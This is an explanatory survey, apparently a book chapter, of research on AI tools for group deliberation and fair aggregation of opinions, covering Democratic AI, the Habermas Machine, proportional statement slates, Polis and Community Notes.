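Koster, Balaguer and colleagues (2022), in *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI*, used this approach to look for a popular way of dividing money. In their online game, four players get coins each round and decide how many to put into a common fund. The fund grows by 60 per cent, and a redistribution rule determines how much each player gets back. One player always gets 10 coins, while the other three get the same amount as one another, from 2 to 10 coins depending on the group.

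If the rule divides the fund equally, a player gets back only 0.4 of each coin she contributes. Suppose all four players have 10 coins. If everyone contributes everything, each finishes the round with 16. But a player who keeps her coins while the others contribute all of theirs finishes with 22, and if everyone keeps their coins, they all finish with 10. Contributions under the equal split fell over the ten rounds.

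Koster and colleagues compared three familiar rules. To see how they differ, suppose the rich player puts in 5 of her 10 coins and each of three poor players puts in both of her coins. The fund then grows from 11 coins to 17.6.

| Rule | How it divides the fund | Rich player gets | Each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | Equally | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| Libertarian | By number of coins contributed | 8.0 | 3.2 |
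| Liberal egalitarian | By fraction of own coins contributed | 2.5 | 5.0 |

Under both egalitarian rules, the rich player gets back less than the 5 coins she put in, so she has a reason to stop contributing, which would shrink the fund for everyone. The libertarian rule gives her a profit but leaves the others far behind, and they have three of the four votes.

Testing thousands of rules on real people would have taken too long, so Koster and colleagues trained neural networks to imitate how earlier players had contributed. These simulated players also voted. In pilot games, the best predictor of a real player's vote was her payout relative to the coins she started with. The researchers therefore set the chance that a simulated player votes for rule A over rule B at

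σ(1.4 × (relative payout under A − relative payout under B))

where σ is the same curve that reward models use. Reinforcement learning then adjusted the redistribution rule to win as many simulated votes as possible against a rival. New human players tried the result, and the researchers used their games to improve the simulation and train again.

The AI's rule was close to the liberal egalitarian one, since it paid players according to the fraction of their coins they contributed. But anyone who contributed less than about half of them got back almost nothing.

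New groups played ten rounds under the AI's rule and ten under a rival rule, then voted on which to play again for more money. Each rule's chance of being chosen equalled its share of the four votes, as if one ballot were drawn at random, so nobody could gain by voting for the rule they liked less.

| Rival to the AI's rule | Share of votes for the AI's rule |
|---|---|
| Strict egalitarian | 66.2% |
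| Libertarian | 60.8% |
| Liberal egalitarian | 54.5% |
| AI rule trained on self-interested simulated players | 57.2% |
| Human referees | 62.4% |

The human referees were 61 former players who practised for about an hour and earned £2 for each vote they won. They tended to pay poor players too little for giving a large part of what they had. The AI's lead over the liberal egalitarian rule was much smaller, and in the most unequal groups the AI won 47.4 per cent of the vote, which was not reliably different from the rule's share.

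The fourth rival shows why realistic simulation matters. Koster and colleagues trained a second AI designer on simulated players who only maximised their own winnings. When players had unequal numbers of coins, its rule paid out mainly to the three poorer players, who held three of the four votes. But when real people played, the rich players soon stopped contributing, and the poorer players lost out too.

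Koster and colleagues acknowledge that a system that maximises votes can sacrifice a minority's interests, and they suggest building protections for minorities into the objective. The rich player in their game already had some protection because the others needed her money, but a minority with nothing the majority needs would lack that protection.

*Deep mechanism design*, a later article about this line of research, describes what the AI did when everyone started with the same number of coins. Fully informed, rational players would all do best under the libertarian rule, which returns each player's own contribution with interest. The AI paid generous players even more than that, presumably so that people who didn't know the rule would learn sooner that contributing pays. Its version won more votes than the libertarian rule. Part of its popularity therefore came from how quickly people could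 learn it in ten rounds, which may matter less for a tax system that people live under for decades.

### From payouts to statements

A redistribution rule divides a sum of money, but many groups need to agree on a text. *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues, 2022) describes a language model trained to write such texts, with 70 billion parameters, or adjustable numbers. The researchers collected people's written opinions on thousands of moral and political questions, such as whether to raise taxes on the rich. The model wrote candidate statements for each group, and people rated each statement's quality and how much they agreed with it. The system then chose among new candidates by predicting how much each member would approve.

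Combining those predictions requires a welfare function. Bakker and colleagues tried several, ranging from the utilitarian sum to the Rawlsian minimum. Suppose a system predicts these ratings, on a scale from 1 to 7, for five people and two statements:

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cara | Dev | Ella | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 1 | 25 | 1 |
| Q | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 4 | 24 | 4 |

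P wins on the sum, but Q wins on the minimum. If Ella exaggerates how much she likes Q and her predicted score for it rises from 4 to 7, Q also wins on the sum, by 27 to 25. Rankings would limit her influence, because they record only that she prefers Q.

More than 70 per cent of the time, people preferred the trained model's statements to those of language models that had only received instructions. The trained model also clearly beat a version that skipped the final step of ranking the candidates. In another test, the researchers secretly left some members' opinions out when they generated the statement, and those members were more likely to disagree with it, so the model wasn't just writing generalities that anyone would accept.

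### How the Habermas Machine works

In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation*, Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) extended this work into a full procedure for small groups. Their system, the Habermas Machine, is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people would reach agreement if they deliberated under ideal conditions. The system acts as a go-between, and the members never speak to each other directly. A typical group of five spends about 15 minutes on a question such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.

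1. Each member spends five minutes writing down her opinion and her reasons in private. The average length is 65 words.
2. A language model reads all the opinions and writes a set of candidate group statements.
3. A personalised reward model predicts from each member's opinion how she would rank the candidates.
4. A voting rule combines the predicted rankings, and the system shows the group the leading candidates.
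5. The members rank these statements themselves, and the same voting rule selects a winner.
6. Each member writes a private critique of the winner. The system uses the critiques to write and select revised statements, which the members rank again. They then choose between the best original statement and the best revised one.

The voting rule is the Schulze method, devised by Markus Schulze. It starts from pairwise majorities, and if one option beats every other, that option wins. It would therefore choose option D in both of the town's profiles. When the majorities form a cycle, the method compares chains of victories, and each chain is only as strong as its smallest majority. The table compares the chains in the cyclic profile without D by the size of their smallest majority.

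| Pair | Strongest chain in one direction | Strongest chain in the other | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | A beats B: 67 | B beats C, C beats A: 65 | A above B |
| B and C | B beats C: 68 | C beats A, A beats B: 65 | B above C |
| A and C | A beats B, B beats C: 67 | C beats A: 65 | A above C |

So A wins. The method in effect overrules the smallest majority in the cycle, the 65 residents who prefer C to A. Like Borda, it violates Arrow's independence condition.

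In exchange, the Schulze method is not affected by copies of an option, which is useful when a language model writes the options. Adding an exact copy of C to this profile changed the Borda winner from A to B. Under the Schulze method A still wins, because the copy loses to B by the same 68 votes as C does, so A has a chain of strength 67 against the copy too.

But the Schulze method gives a minority no special protection. In the example with five people, it picks P by four votes to one, however strongly Ella objects. When Tessler and colleagues moved from ratings to this rule, they gave up the option to consider only the unhappiest member. In their 2026 discussion of the system, they explain that adding up ratings assumes that one person's strength of preference can be compared with another's, and may reward people who exaggerate. Any extra weight for a minority has to come from the wording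 of the statements.

### What the experiments found

The experiments involved 5,734 people in the United Kingdom. To compare the AI with human mediators, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. They trained the mediators and promised them a generous bonus for every statement that the group preferred to the AI's. Members chose the AI's statement 56 per cent of the time and the human's 44 per cent.

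This is a fairly narrow win over amateurs. The AI's statements were also longer, averaging 126 words to the humans' 105, though members still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. A separate panel of 155 people rated the AI's statements clearer and more informative, but its ratings showed no detectable difference in whether the AI's and humans' statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority's view. The AI's larger practical advantage is that it can write a statement in seconds, while a person needs several minutes.

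In three further sets of groups, with 1,692 people in total, members preferred the revised statement to the original between 64 and 68 per cent of the time. They might have liked whichever statement came after more work, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. All of them wrote critiques, but the system used the critiques to write only some of the statements it showed them. The groups ranked the statements written using the critiques higher, so the content of the critiques made a difference.

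The researchers also asked people for their views before and after the process. They measured agreement as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, so a three-to-two split scores 20 and a four-to-one split scores 60. The average rose by about eight points, a modest change equivalent to one person switching to the majority side in one of every five groups. In the first set of groups, the share of unanimous groups rose from 22.8 to 38.6 per cent.

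Another 372 people rated each other's opinions instead of group statements, and their level of agreement didn't change, so reading other people's opinions was not enough to produce this effect. An exploratory analysis found similar convergence in the rounds where a human mediator's statement beat the AI's. This suggests that people moved closer because they had a good joint statement to consider, whether a person or the AI wrote it.

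To measure how much weight the statements gave to minorities, the researchers converted each text into an embedding and placed it on a line from disagreement to agreement. They then calculated what mixture of the majority's and minority's positions matched the position of the group statement. Minorities made up 29 per cent of their groups on average. Their positions had a weight of 0.29 in the original statements and 0.36 in the revised ones, so the critiques seem to have moved the statements towards the minority's position.

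On balance, the members' own opinions moved the other way, towards the majority. Of the rounds that began with disagreement, the majority grew in 29 to 32 per cent and the minority in 20 to 26 per cent. A minority can therefore have more than its share of influence on the text and still lose supporters. The measure of influence is rough, because a text's position on the line explained only about 41 per cent of the variation in how strongly its writer agreed or disagreed.

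Most participants came from an online recruitment site. For a more representative sample, the researchers invited 200 people who matched the UK population on age, ethnicity, region and other characteristics to three weekly sessions in spring 2023. Agreement within groups rose as before. All the groups discussed the same nine questions, and on five of them there was some evidence that opinion moved in the same direction across groups. For example, support for reducing the number of people in prison rose from 60 to 75 per cent. Views on Brexit didn't move.

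Groups could move in the same direction because of good arguments, or because the AI that wrote for all of them had a political slant. Tessler and colleagues found no significant relationship between how far groups moved and whether their statements leaned towards one side. That is reassuring, though the test used the same rough measure of a text's position. The sessions also lacked the experts and factual briefings that real citizens' assemblies usually have, and the Habermas Machine doesn't check facts. If everyone in a group is misinformed in the same way, their statement will probably contain the same error.

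The researchers tested the system with parts removed and found that the simulated election mattered most, according to Tessler and colleagues' 2026 discussion. In the 2022 experiment, the ranking step also made a large difference. The main achievement may therefore be predicting which of many statements a group will accept, rather than writing any one of them especially well.

These results are dated, since the Habermas Machine ran on versions of Chinchilla, a language model from 2022. Its specially trained predictor did better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, a larger and newer model that was given only instructions. But Gemini 1.5 Pro is now several generations old, so developers can't tell from this comparison whether special training is still worthwhile.

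### Larger groups and newer tools

In the experiments, at most five people contributed to each statement. Current language models can read thousands of opinions at once, but Tessler and colleagues warn that statements for very large groups could become short and bland. It would also be hard to check whether the AI had invented some of the opinions, they warn. They propose combining opinions in stages. A thousand residents could form 100 tables of ten, and the system would find a statement for each table. It would then combine the statements of ten tables at a time, and finally combine the ten results. Residents could check the text at every stage.

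The proposal is untested, and stages can distort a group's opinion. If each stage followed its majority, a view could prevail with the support of only 216 of the 1,000 residents: six of the ten people at each of six tables, in each of six clusters of ten tables. Statements that gave minorities their proportional weight at every stage would avoid this, but the result in groups of five would then have to hold when the inputs are themselves compromises.

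The predictions may also be less accurate for some people than for others. Tessler and colleagues note that language models can misread people who write in non-standard English or struggle to put their views into words. Everyone gets one vote in the simulated election, but this does little for a person whose vote the system predicts wrongly. The real ballot only partly corrects the problem, because a statement that person would have liked may never reach it. Tessler and colleagues suggest showing people the predictions and letting them correct mistakes.

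In *Agora* (Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues, 2026), people write the proposals and the AI only predicts the votes. An AI interviewer talked to 90 Americans about the minimum wage and about whether firms should favour domestic job applicants. Students then drafted policies on these subjects, saw the AI's predictions of how much each interviewee would support them, and revised their drafts to win more support.

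The researchers randomly assigned 44 students to two versions. One showed only the predicted support, and the other also let students hear clips of the interviewees explaining their views. Students with access to the clips reported understanding other perspectives better, and their drafts acknowledged more viewpoints. The study was small and designed to teach a skill, not to settle policy. In 82 per cent of cases, the AI's predictions matched the positions that interviewees had stated beforehand. That figure doesn't measure how well the AI predicted their reactions to the students' new drafts. Predicting those reactions is harder, and finding an option D depends on it.

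People may also be reluctant to take part. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (Sharoff, 2026) describes a survey of 1,850 people in Germany who were less willing to join a deliberation if AI helped to run it. They were responding to a description, without having seen what an AI produced. The Habermas Machine's participants knew that an algorithm had written the statements and still endorsed them, but they had already signed up for a study.

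### What does endorsement show?

Two people can endorse the same text for very different reasons. One resident might back the daytime closure to protect children, and another because she expects a car park to bring customers to her shop. If the car park lost money, their agreement could end. The court in the breach-of-contract case would be in a similar position if it voted only on the verdict.

In *The Deliberative Deficit*, Flechtner (2026) argues that groups deciding questions of value should aim for a different kind of agreement, close to List's meta-agreement, in which people share an understanding of how the considerations bear on the choice. Researchers can measure this by asking people to rate a list of considerations and rank some policies, before and after a discussion. They then check whether each pair of people is as similar in their ratings as in their rankings. Two people who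 rank the policies alike but disagree about every consideration would lower the group's score.

Tessler and colleagues didn't measure whether groups came to share any reasoning. But Flechtner doesn't show that they failed to, because the new evidence in *The Deliberative Deficit* comes from groups made up entirely of AI agents, whereas in the Habermas Machine people supply the opinions and critiques and vote on the results. The objection also matters more for some decisions than for others. A town can build a car park without agreeing why, but a group that writes a principle for judges or chatbots to apply to new cases will soon need to know what the principle is for.

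A different objection is that consensus is the wrong goal. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (Zaghouani, 2026) cites Volpe's 2025 argument that optimising for consensus may conflict with people's freedom to work out and express their own positions together. Volpe adds that the system misreads Habermas, who, on Volpe's reading, thought some consensus was a precondition for the right kind of discussion, not that discussion should be organised to end in consensus. Zaghouani takes the criticism to mean that people must be able to see how a statement represents them and challenge it.

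Zaghouani proposes a system that would link each clause of a statement to the contributions behind it. To test a link, the system would remove someone's contribution, rewrite the clause and check whether it changed. Each statement would also include a line naming the remaining conflicts of value. These ideas address the criticism fairly directly, but Zaghouani presents them as a design and hasn't tested them with a real group.

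In their 2026 discussion, Tessler and colleagues reply that common ground doesn't require everyone to hold the same view. People can accept something for the purposes of a conversation without believing it deeply. A group statement might say where members agree and where they differ, which would give them an agenda for their next meeting. Members might also endorse a statement because they think the process was fair. The AI's texts are only proposals, which people can criticise, change or reject.

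The reply shows that the method doesn't have to produce false harmony. But the Habermas Machine was trained to write statements that people would endorse, and a frank account of a disagreement gets selected only if the system predicts that members will rank it highly. The reply also makes high endorsement harder to interpret. Supporters and opponents of Brexit could endorse a statement that the country is divided over Brexit and be no closer to a decision. The change in people's own positions is better evidence of agreement, and it was much smaller than the endorsement ratings might suggest. A group that wants to show its disagreements could publish several statements instead of one.

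Critics also worry about what people lose when they don't talk to each other. *Computation and Deliberation*, published in Communications of the ACM in response to the 2024 experiments, argues that AI should strengthen the human relationships in democratic participation. Tessler and colleagues accept that private mediation gives people no chance to build trust. But private mediation also spares people from social pressure and from being talked over. Which matters more probably depends on whether the group's members will have to live and work together afterwards.

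### Preparing people to talk to each other

AI could instead help people before they meet and leave the discussion to them. Li, Qian and colleagues tested this in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (October 2026), a randomised trial of 1,173 Americans in 391 groups of three. Each group discussed one of three policies by text chat: ending federal funding for public broadcasting, requiring people to work to receive Medicaid health cover, or letting police use live facial recognition in public.

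Before the discussion, everyone read a short neutral briefing and then spent seven minutes on one of three tasks. Some talked to a chatbot that asked what they thought, which of their beliefs were facts and which were assumptions, and how an opponent might reason. It was instructed to stay neutral and not press anyone to change their mind. Others answered similar questions in writing without help. The rest watched an unrelated video.

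Li and colleagues scored the discussions with the Discourse Quality Index, which political scientists developed to assess parliamentary debate. People score higher when they give reasons, respect counterarguments and look for solutions that both sides could accept. For example, someone who accepts the benefits of facial recognition but proposes limiting it to searches with a warrant scores higher than someone who only says "I'm against it."

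Groups that used the chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than those that watched the video, and 0.27 higher than those that reflected alone. About 62 per cent of the chatbot groups scored above the median video group, compared with an expected 50 per cent if the chatbot had no effect. The gain came from groups whose members started on opposite sides, which scored 0.38 standard deviations higher than the video groups. In groups without opposing views, there was no clear difference.

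Reflecting alone didn't improve the discussions. It made people less confident that they understood the policy, but it left them with slightly more extreme positions than people who had watched the video. This fits an older worry that people who think by themselves mostly find arguments for what they already believe.

The chatbot doesn't seem to have steered people towards a particular view. Thirty per cent of its users changed their rating of the policy before the discussion, compared with 17 per cent of those who watched the video. But by the end, people in all three conditions had moved by about the same amount on average, and the direction of change didn't differ either. The chatbot's users also reported understanding the other side's reasons better before the discussion, but that advantage had largely faded by the end, perhaps because talking to real opponents had a similar effect on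 everyone.

One weakness of the trial is that the same AI model, Gemma 4, guided the reflection and scored the quality of the discussions, so its scores might favour the style of argument it had encouraged. Li and colleagues compared its scores with those of another Google model and had people check 108 messages, and they report good agreement. That makes a large bias less likely, but a panel of human judges scoring every discussion would have been more convincing.

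Flechtner's criticism applies here too, since the index measures how people talk about the issue, not whether they reach a shared understanding of it. Studies of human deliberation have found that a respectful, well-run discussion can still fail to improve people's reasoning. In the trial, the gap between the most extreme opinions in a group narrowed by 0.56 points on a seven-point scale after the chatbot, 0.45 after reflecting alone and 0.37 after the video. But the groups didn't have to write a proposal or make a decision, so the trial can't show whether better preparation would have led them to one that more people could support. Everyone in a group had also done the same task beforehand, while at a public meeting some people would arrive prepared and others wouldn't.

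## Can a summary of public opinion be guaranteed to include minorities?

A group statement can win a fair vote and still leave out what a large part of the group thinks. Suppose ten of the town's residents rate three statements about the main street from 0 (doesn't express their view at all) to 6 (expresses it perfectly).

| Statement | Five shopkeepers | Three parents | Two cyclists | Sum | Minimum |
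|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open: "Keep the street open to cars." | 6 | 1 | 0 | 33 | 0 |
| Closed: "Close the street to cars for good." | 0 | 4 | 6 | 24 | 0 |
| Vague: "The street should be safe and lively." | 3 | 3 | 3 | 30 | 3 |

If the town can publish only one statement, it could choose Open, which has the highest sum, but readers would learn nothing about the parents and cyclists. Vague has the highest minimum, but readers would learn almost nothing about anyone from it. Publishing Open and Closed together would be much more informative. Choosing a slate of statements is like electing a committee, and social choice theorists have defined what it means for a committee to be proportional.

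### What a group can claim

If n people share a slate of k statements, a group of n/k people with a common view has a fair claim to one statement. In the example, that is 10/2 = 5 people. In *Generative Social Choice*, Sara Fish and colleagues turned this idea into an exact condition they call balanced justified representation.

Write uᵢ(x) for person i's rating of statement x. Assign everyone to one statement on the slate, with the same number of people per statement (give or take one if n/k isn't a whole number), and write w(i) for person i's statement. The slate meets the condition if some assignment leaves no group S, statement x and rating t for which all of the following hold:

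- S contains at least n/k people.
- uᵢ(x) ≥ t for everyone in S.
- uᵢ(w(i)) < t for everyone in S.

The statement x can be anything that someone could write, including a text that nobody has thought of yet.

The slate of Open and Vague fails because the parents and cyclists get a statement they rate 3 or lower however we assign the residents, and all five rate Closed at 4 or higher. The slate of Open and Closed passes if the shopkeepers get Open and the others get Closed. The shopkeepers and cyclists then have a statement they rate 6, so no alternative could be better for them, and the three parents are too few to make a claim alone.

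"Balanced" means that each statement represents an equal number of people. Suppose five statements must represent ten people, eight of whom hold one view and two the opposite. A slate with one statement for the eight and four for the two would satisfy the older condition of justified representation, because everybody can find a statement they approve of, but it would badly mislead a reader about what the group thinks. The slate fails the balanced version because each statement must represent two people, which leaves six of the eight with a statement they reject.

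The condition is weaker than its name suggests, because it only requires one member of a group to have a good statement, even if the others don't. Fish and colleagues considered a stronger version, in which no large enough group could find a statement that every member prefers to the one representing them. They showed that sometimes no slate satisfies this version.

The guarantee also protects only groups above a minimum size. If one parent adopts the shopkeepers' view, the parents and cyclists number four, and a slate of two no longer has to include a statement they prefer to Vague. A slate of three would protect them again, because a group would then need only 10/3 people, which rounds up to four. The number of statements therefore determines how small a minority can be and still be protected, and whoever commissions the summary usually chooses that number.

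### How to build a proportional slate

Nobody can list every possible statement and have everyone rate them all. Fish and colleagues instead put two kinds of question to a language model:

- How would this person rate this statement? (They call this a discriminative query.)
- For this set of people and a number r, which statement has the highest r-th best rating? (This is a generative query.) If r is the size of the whole set, the model looks for something that even the least satisfied person can accept. If r is 1, it only has to please one person.

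The algorithm then builds the slate one statement at a time. It requests the statement whose (n/k)-th best rating is highest, adds it to the slate, and removes the n/k people who like it most, then repeats this with the people who are left.

In the town, the algorithm first compares the fifth-best ratings, which are 6 for Open, 4 for Closed and 3 for Vague. It picks Open and removes the shopkeepers. Among the other five residents, the fifth-best ratings are 4 for Closed, 3 for Vague and 0 for Open, so it picks Closed.

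If the model answers both kinds of question correctly, the slate always meets the condition. Suppose a group of at least n/k people all rate some statement x at t or higher. At the start of the round that removes the first member of this group, the whole group is still there, so x has at least n/k ratings of t or higher. The algorithm picks the best statement available, so its choice has at least that many too. It then removes the people who like that choice most, so each of them rates it at t or higher. At least one member of the group therefore ends up with a statement they rate at t or higher, which is what the condition requires.

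The proof needs a model that can consider everyone's comments at once. Suppose five statements must represent 100 people, and the model can handle only 16 people's comments at a time. All 100 might like some statement, but for any 16 people there might also be one that only they like, and the model could return that one every time. Five such statements please at most 80 people. The remaining 20 are enough to claim a statement, but they like none of the five. No procedure can avoid this with such a model, however many times it queries the model.

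Fish and colleagues consider this case contrived because real opinions have more structure. If people differ mainly along a few dimensions, such as how religious or how economically liberal they are, a random sample is enough to find good statements, and its size doesn't need to grow with the population. This matters for a national consultation, where the full set of responses would be hard to process even for a model that accepts very long inputs.

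### Testing the answers on people

In practice, the guarantee depends on how well a real model answers the two questions. Fish and colleagues tested the predicted ratings by surveying 100 Americans about abortion. Participants explained their views at length and each rated five sample statements on a seven-point scale. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, was asked to predict each participant's fifth rating from their answers and other four ratings.

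The model's predictions were off by 0.93 points on average. When two real ratings differed, it put them in the right order 86.7 per cent of the time. The order matters most, because stretching or squeezing the scale doesn't change which statements the algorithm picks. The model did nearly as well (83.3 per cent) on pairs where two people had rated the same statement, so it wasn't just learning that some statements are popular.

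Writing the best statement was harder, because GPT-4o could draft a text for a given set of people but was poor at working out which people might agree. So the researchers grouped participants with a separate clustering method, had GPT-4o write a statement for each group, and kept the one with the best predicted ratings. No one can check whether a much better statement existed, so this half of the guarantee depends on the search not having missed one.

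An earlier version of *Generative Social Choice* reports the method's first trial, which was about how far chatbots should adapt to their users. OpenAI paid for it through a grant programme on democratic input to AI. In November 2023, 100 US residents, chosen to reflect the population's mix of age, gender and race, wrote their views. The algorithm condensed these into five statements, and another 100 people rated them. The researchers then matched each statement to 20 of the people in this second group. Of the 100, 75 said their matched statement captured their view "perfectly", 18 said "mostly", and seven gave it a lower rating.

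These ratings are impressive, but we can't learn much from them about minorities, because the participants largely agreed. Four of the five statements stressed privacy and users' control over their data, and 72 of the original 100 people had raised at least one of those themes. The other statement said chatbots shouldn't mislead people. The researchers also saw people's ratings before matching them to statements, and chose the matching that fit best. This mattered less than it might have, since nobody rated another statement higher than the one they got.

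Abortion was a better test because Americans are so divided about it. A second sample of 100 people rated the five statements from that survey, and 84 said their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally", the top two points of the scale. Only one person chose a rating below "well", the midpoint. So the method can represent a divided public well, at least when the main camps are large. With five statements for 100 people, a view held by only ten was not guaranteed to be included.

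### When the model makes mistakes

The original proof breaks down if the model's answers are even slightly wrong. In a 2025 sequel, Boehmer, Fish and Procaccia worked out how much of the guarantee survives. They allow for four kinds of error:

- Predicted ratings may be wrong by up to β points.
- A new statement may have only a fraction γ of the support that the best one would have.
- People may like it up to δ points less than they should.
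- The model may search only among texts up to a fraction μ of the permitted length. (GPT-4o often wrote less than it was allowed to.)

With a more thorough version of the algorithm, a group must be 1/(γμ) times as large as before to be guaranteed a claim. Even then, its best-served member may get a statement that scores up to 2β + δ points lower than one the group could have had.

Suppose β and δ are both 1, γ is 0.8 and μ is 0.9. A group that would have needed 20 members now needs 28, and it may have to accept a statement three points worse. That is a weak guarantee on a scale with six or seven points, and GPT-4o's errors averaged 0.93, so some were larger. But Boehmer and colleagues proved that no algorithm can improve on the 2β + δ part, and in simulations the slates were much better than the worst case. The method's practical value therefore depends more on how it performs than on the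 theorem.

They also replaced the fixed number of statements with a limit on total length. Each person in effect controls an equal share of the words, and a group can include a statement if its members' combined shares cover its length. If nine people hold one view and one person holds the opposite, a slate with one equally short statement for each side makes them look evenly matched. With a limit of 100 words, the new rule gives the nine about 90 words and the one person about 10. This protects smaller minorities than before, though ten words may not be enough to explain an unusual view.

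Their system, PROSE, uses GPT-4o and needs only a set of comments and a word limit. They tested it on three sets of 80 drug reviews and on 41 people's comments on improving Bowling Green, Kentucky. The table compares PROSE with two simpler methods, one that sorts people into clusters and writes a statement for each, and another that gives GPT-4o all the comments and asks for a proportional slate. Each cell shows the average rating from 1 to 6, followed by the share of 100 test statements that a large enough group would have preferred to what it got.

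| Comments | PROSE | Clustering | Single request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birth control, ratings evenly spread | 3.42, 19% | 3.14, 30% | 2.76, 65% |
| Birth control, mostly extreme ratings | 3.87, 14% | 3.28, 23% | 3.10, 36% |
| Obesity drug | 3.39, 10% | 3.02, 17% | 2.75, 39% |
| Bowling Green | 3.54, 5% | 2.79, 37% | 3.06, 13% |

PROSE did best on every set, and asking a chatbot to "be proportional" is clearly no substitute for an algorithm that enforces proportionality. But PROSE still failed some of the tests, and the ratings came from GPT-4o rather than from the people who wrote the comments. To keep the comparison fair, Boehmer and colleagues scored the slates with a different prompt from the one PROSE uses. They report that the two prompts' predictions correlated only weakly, so at least one prompt predicts people's ratings inaccurately.

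When a group has to settle on one statement, a minority needs a different kind of protection. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2026) propose using the proportional veto core, an older idea that gives every group of voters the power to block a share of the alternatives in proportion to its size. Roughly, a fifth of the voters can block a statement if they all prefer the same four fifths of the alternatives to it. Procaccia and his colleagues point out that the Habermas Machine leaves the choice to a voting rule without defining what counts as common ground, and the veto core would supply a definition. The piece-by-piece search in *Generating Fair Consensus Statements with Social Choice on Token-Level MDPs* produced statements with better agreement for the worst-off party than those from several other methods, including the Habermas Machine.

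### Polis and Community Notes

Polis is an online platform where people submit short statements about a policy question and vote on each other's. Governments in Taiwan and elsewhere have used it. Like the other best-known systems already in public use, it doesn't rely on a language model to write or choose statements.

Polis treats each person's votes as a row of numbers, with one value for agreeing and another for disagreeing. It uses these rows to place people on a map, with those who vote alike close together, and then divides them into a few groups. For each group, it shows the statements that set its members apart from everyone else. It also shows statements with support in every group.

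It finds these shared statements partly by multiplying the groups' levels of agreement. Suppose the town splits into groups of 80 and 20. If 95 per cent of the large group and 5 per cent of the small one agree with a statement, it has 77 supporters but a score of only 0.95 × 0.05 ≈ 0.05. A statement that 70 per cent of each group supports has 70 supporters but a score of 0.49. The larger group therefore can't push a statement to the top on its own.

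A minority can appear on this map without an AI predicting anything about it, which makes the result easier to trust. But Polis can only show statements that somebody submitted, so a compromise that nobody proposes won't appear. The map also isn't guaranteed to show every group of a given size, and people with an unusual view may be placed in a larger group that mostly disagrees with them. *The New Mathematics of Democracy* (2026) also points out that each participant votes on only a small fraction of the statements. Any claim about what a group thinks therefore involves filling in many missing votes.

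Community Notes, the fact-checking system on X, is instead designed to find agreement between people who usually disagree, an approach called bridging. Volunteers write notes that correct or add context to a post, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everybody only if raters who usually disagree with each other both find it helpful. Meta has modelled its own programme on Community Notes.

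The system predicts each rating with a formula that *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) reproduces:

predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n

Here μ is the general level of ratings, i_u is how generous rater u tends to be, f_u is the rater's position on the main line of disagreement, and f_n is how strongly the note appeals to one end of that line. The remaining helpfulness is i_n, which X uses to decide whether to show the note. X doesn't ask raters about their politics. It chooses the values that minimize the squared error between predicted and actual ratings, plus a penalty for large values.

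For example, suppose 90 raters are at +1 on the line and 10 at −1, a helpful rating counts as 1 and an unhelpful one as 0, and μ is 0.5. If we ignore the penalty and treat all raters as equally generous, two notes might come out like this:

| | Note 1 | Note 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Helpful to raters at +1 | 100% | 80% |
| Helpful to raters at −1 | 0% | 80% |
| Helpful to all raters | 90% | 80% |
| f_n (one-sided appeal) | 0.5 | 0 |
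| i_n (helpfulness across the divide) | 0 | 0.3 |

Note 1 has more support, but all of it comes from one side, so Note 2 gets the higher score. Adding another thousand raters at +1 who like Note 1 wouldn't change this.

So the smaller side can stop a note it dislikes, but it can't get its own view shown. A proportional slate does almost the opposite, because it must include a view shared by 20 per cent of people even if everybody else hates it. Bridging seems right for a fact-check, which serves no purpose if half the readers dismiss it as partisan, but it would be a poor way to report what a population thinks.

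The formula also models disagreement along only one dimension. According to *Two Fault Lines* (2026), X does this to avoid mistaking noise for patterns, and expects to add dimensions as it collects more data. Until then, a note can appeal to both sides of the main divide and still offend a religious or regional minority whose objections lie along a different one.

Some evidence suggests that bridging changes which notes are approved. Until 28 February 2022, a simple majority of raters decided. *Algorithmic Intervention Decreases Polarization in Content Moderation* (2026) compares the eight months before the switch to bridging with the seven months after it, and concludes that the switch reduced polarization. The comparison can't rule out the effects of other changes during those months. A banner also told contributors that majorities no longer decided, so some may have started to write and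 rate differently. The data come from the programme's early days, when it was called Birdwatch.

Waiting for both sides to rate a note takes time, and a popular post may reach most of its readers before the note appears. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of fact-checking in different languages, lists this delay among the system's weaknesses. It cites research suggesting that notes rated helpful also tend to be accurate, at least on some subjects, but adds that bridging doesn't address bias by omission. If nobody writes a note on a misleading post, or the two sides never agree on one, readers see no note and can't tell that the post needed one.

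### What automated summaries leave out

Most organisations that collect thousands of comments will ask a language model for a summary rather than run a proportional algorithm. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined what happens to minority views in such summaries. For the study, 3,000 Americans wrote opinions on ten questions about technology, social media and public policy, 300 for each question. Another 4,500 people wrote their own view and then rated a summary on how well it represented that view, how informative and neutral it was, and whether it was fit for policymakers to use.

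The researchers used these ratings to train a small model that predicts how a person with a given opinion would judge a given summary. They then used it to score summaries written by 18 language models. The summaries tended to under-represent minority positions, and their content depended on the order in which the models received the comments.

The small model's scores had a correlation of about 0.48 with people's own ratings, far better than the roughly 0.20 of the best general-purpose model tested as a judge, but still low enough to allow large errors. For instance, the small model might give low scores to summaries whenever an opinion is phrased unusually, as minority opinions may often be. The language models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better. Still, the result fits with PROSE's large lead over a single request to GPT-4o, and an ordinary request for a summary doesn't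 specify how much space a minority should get.

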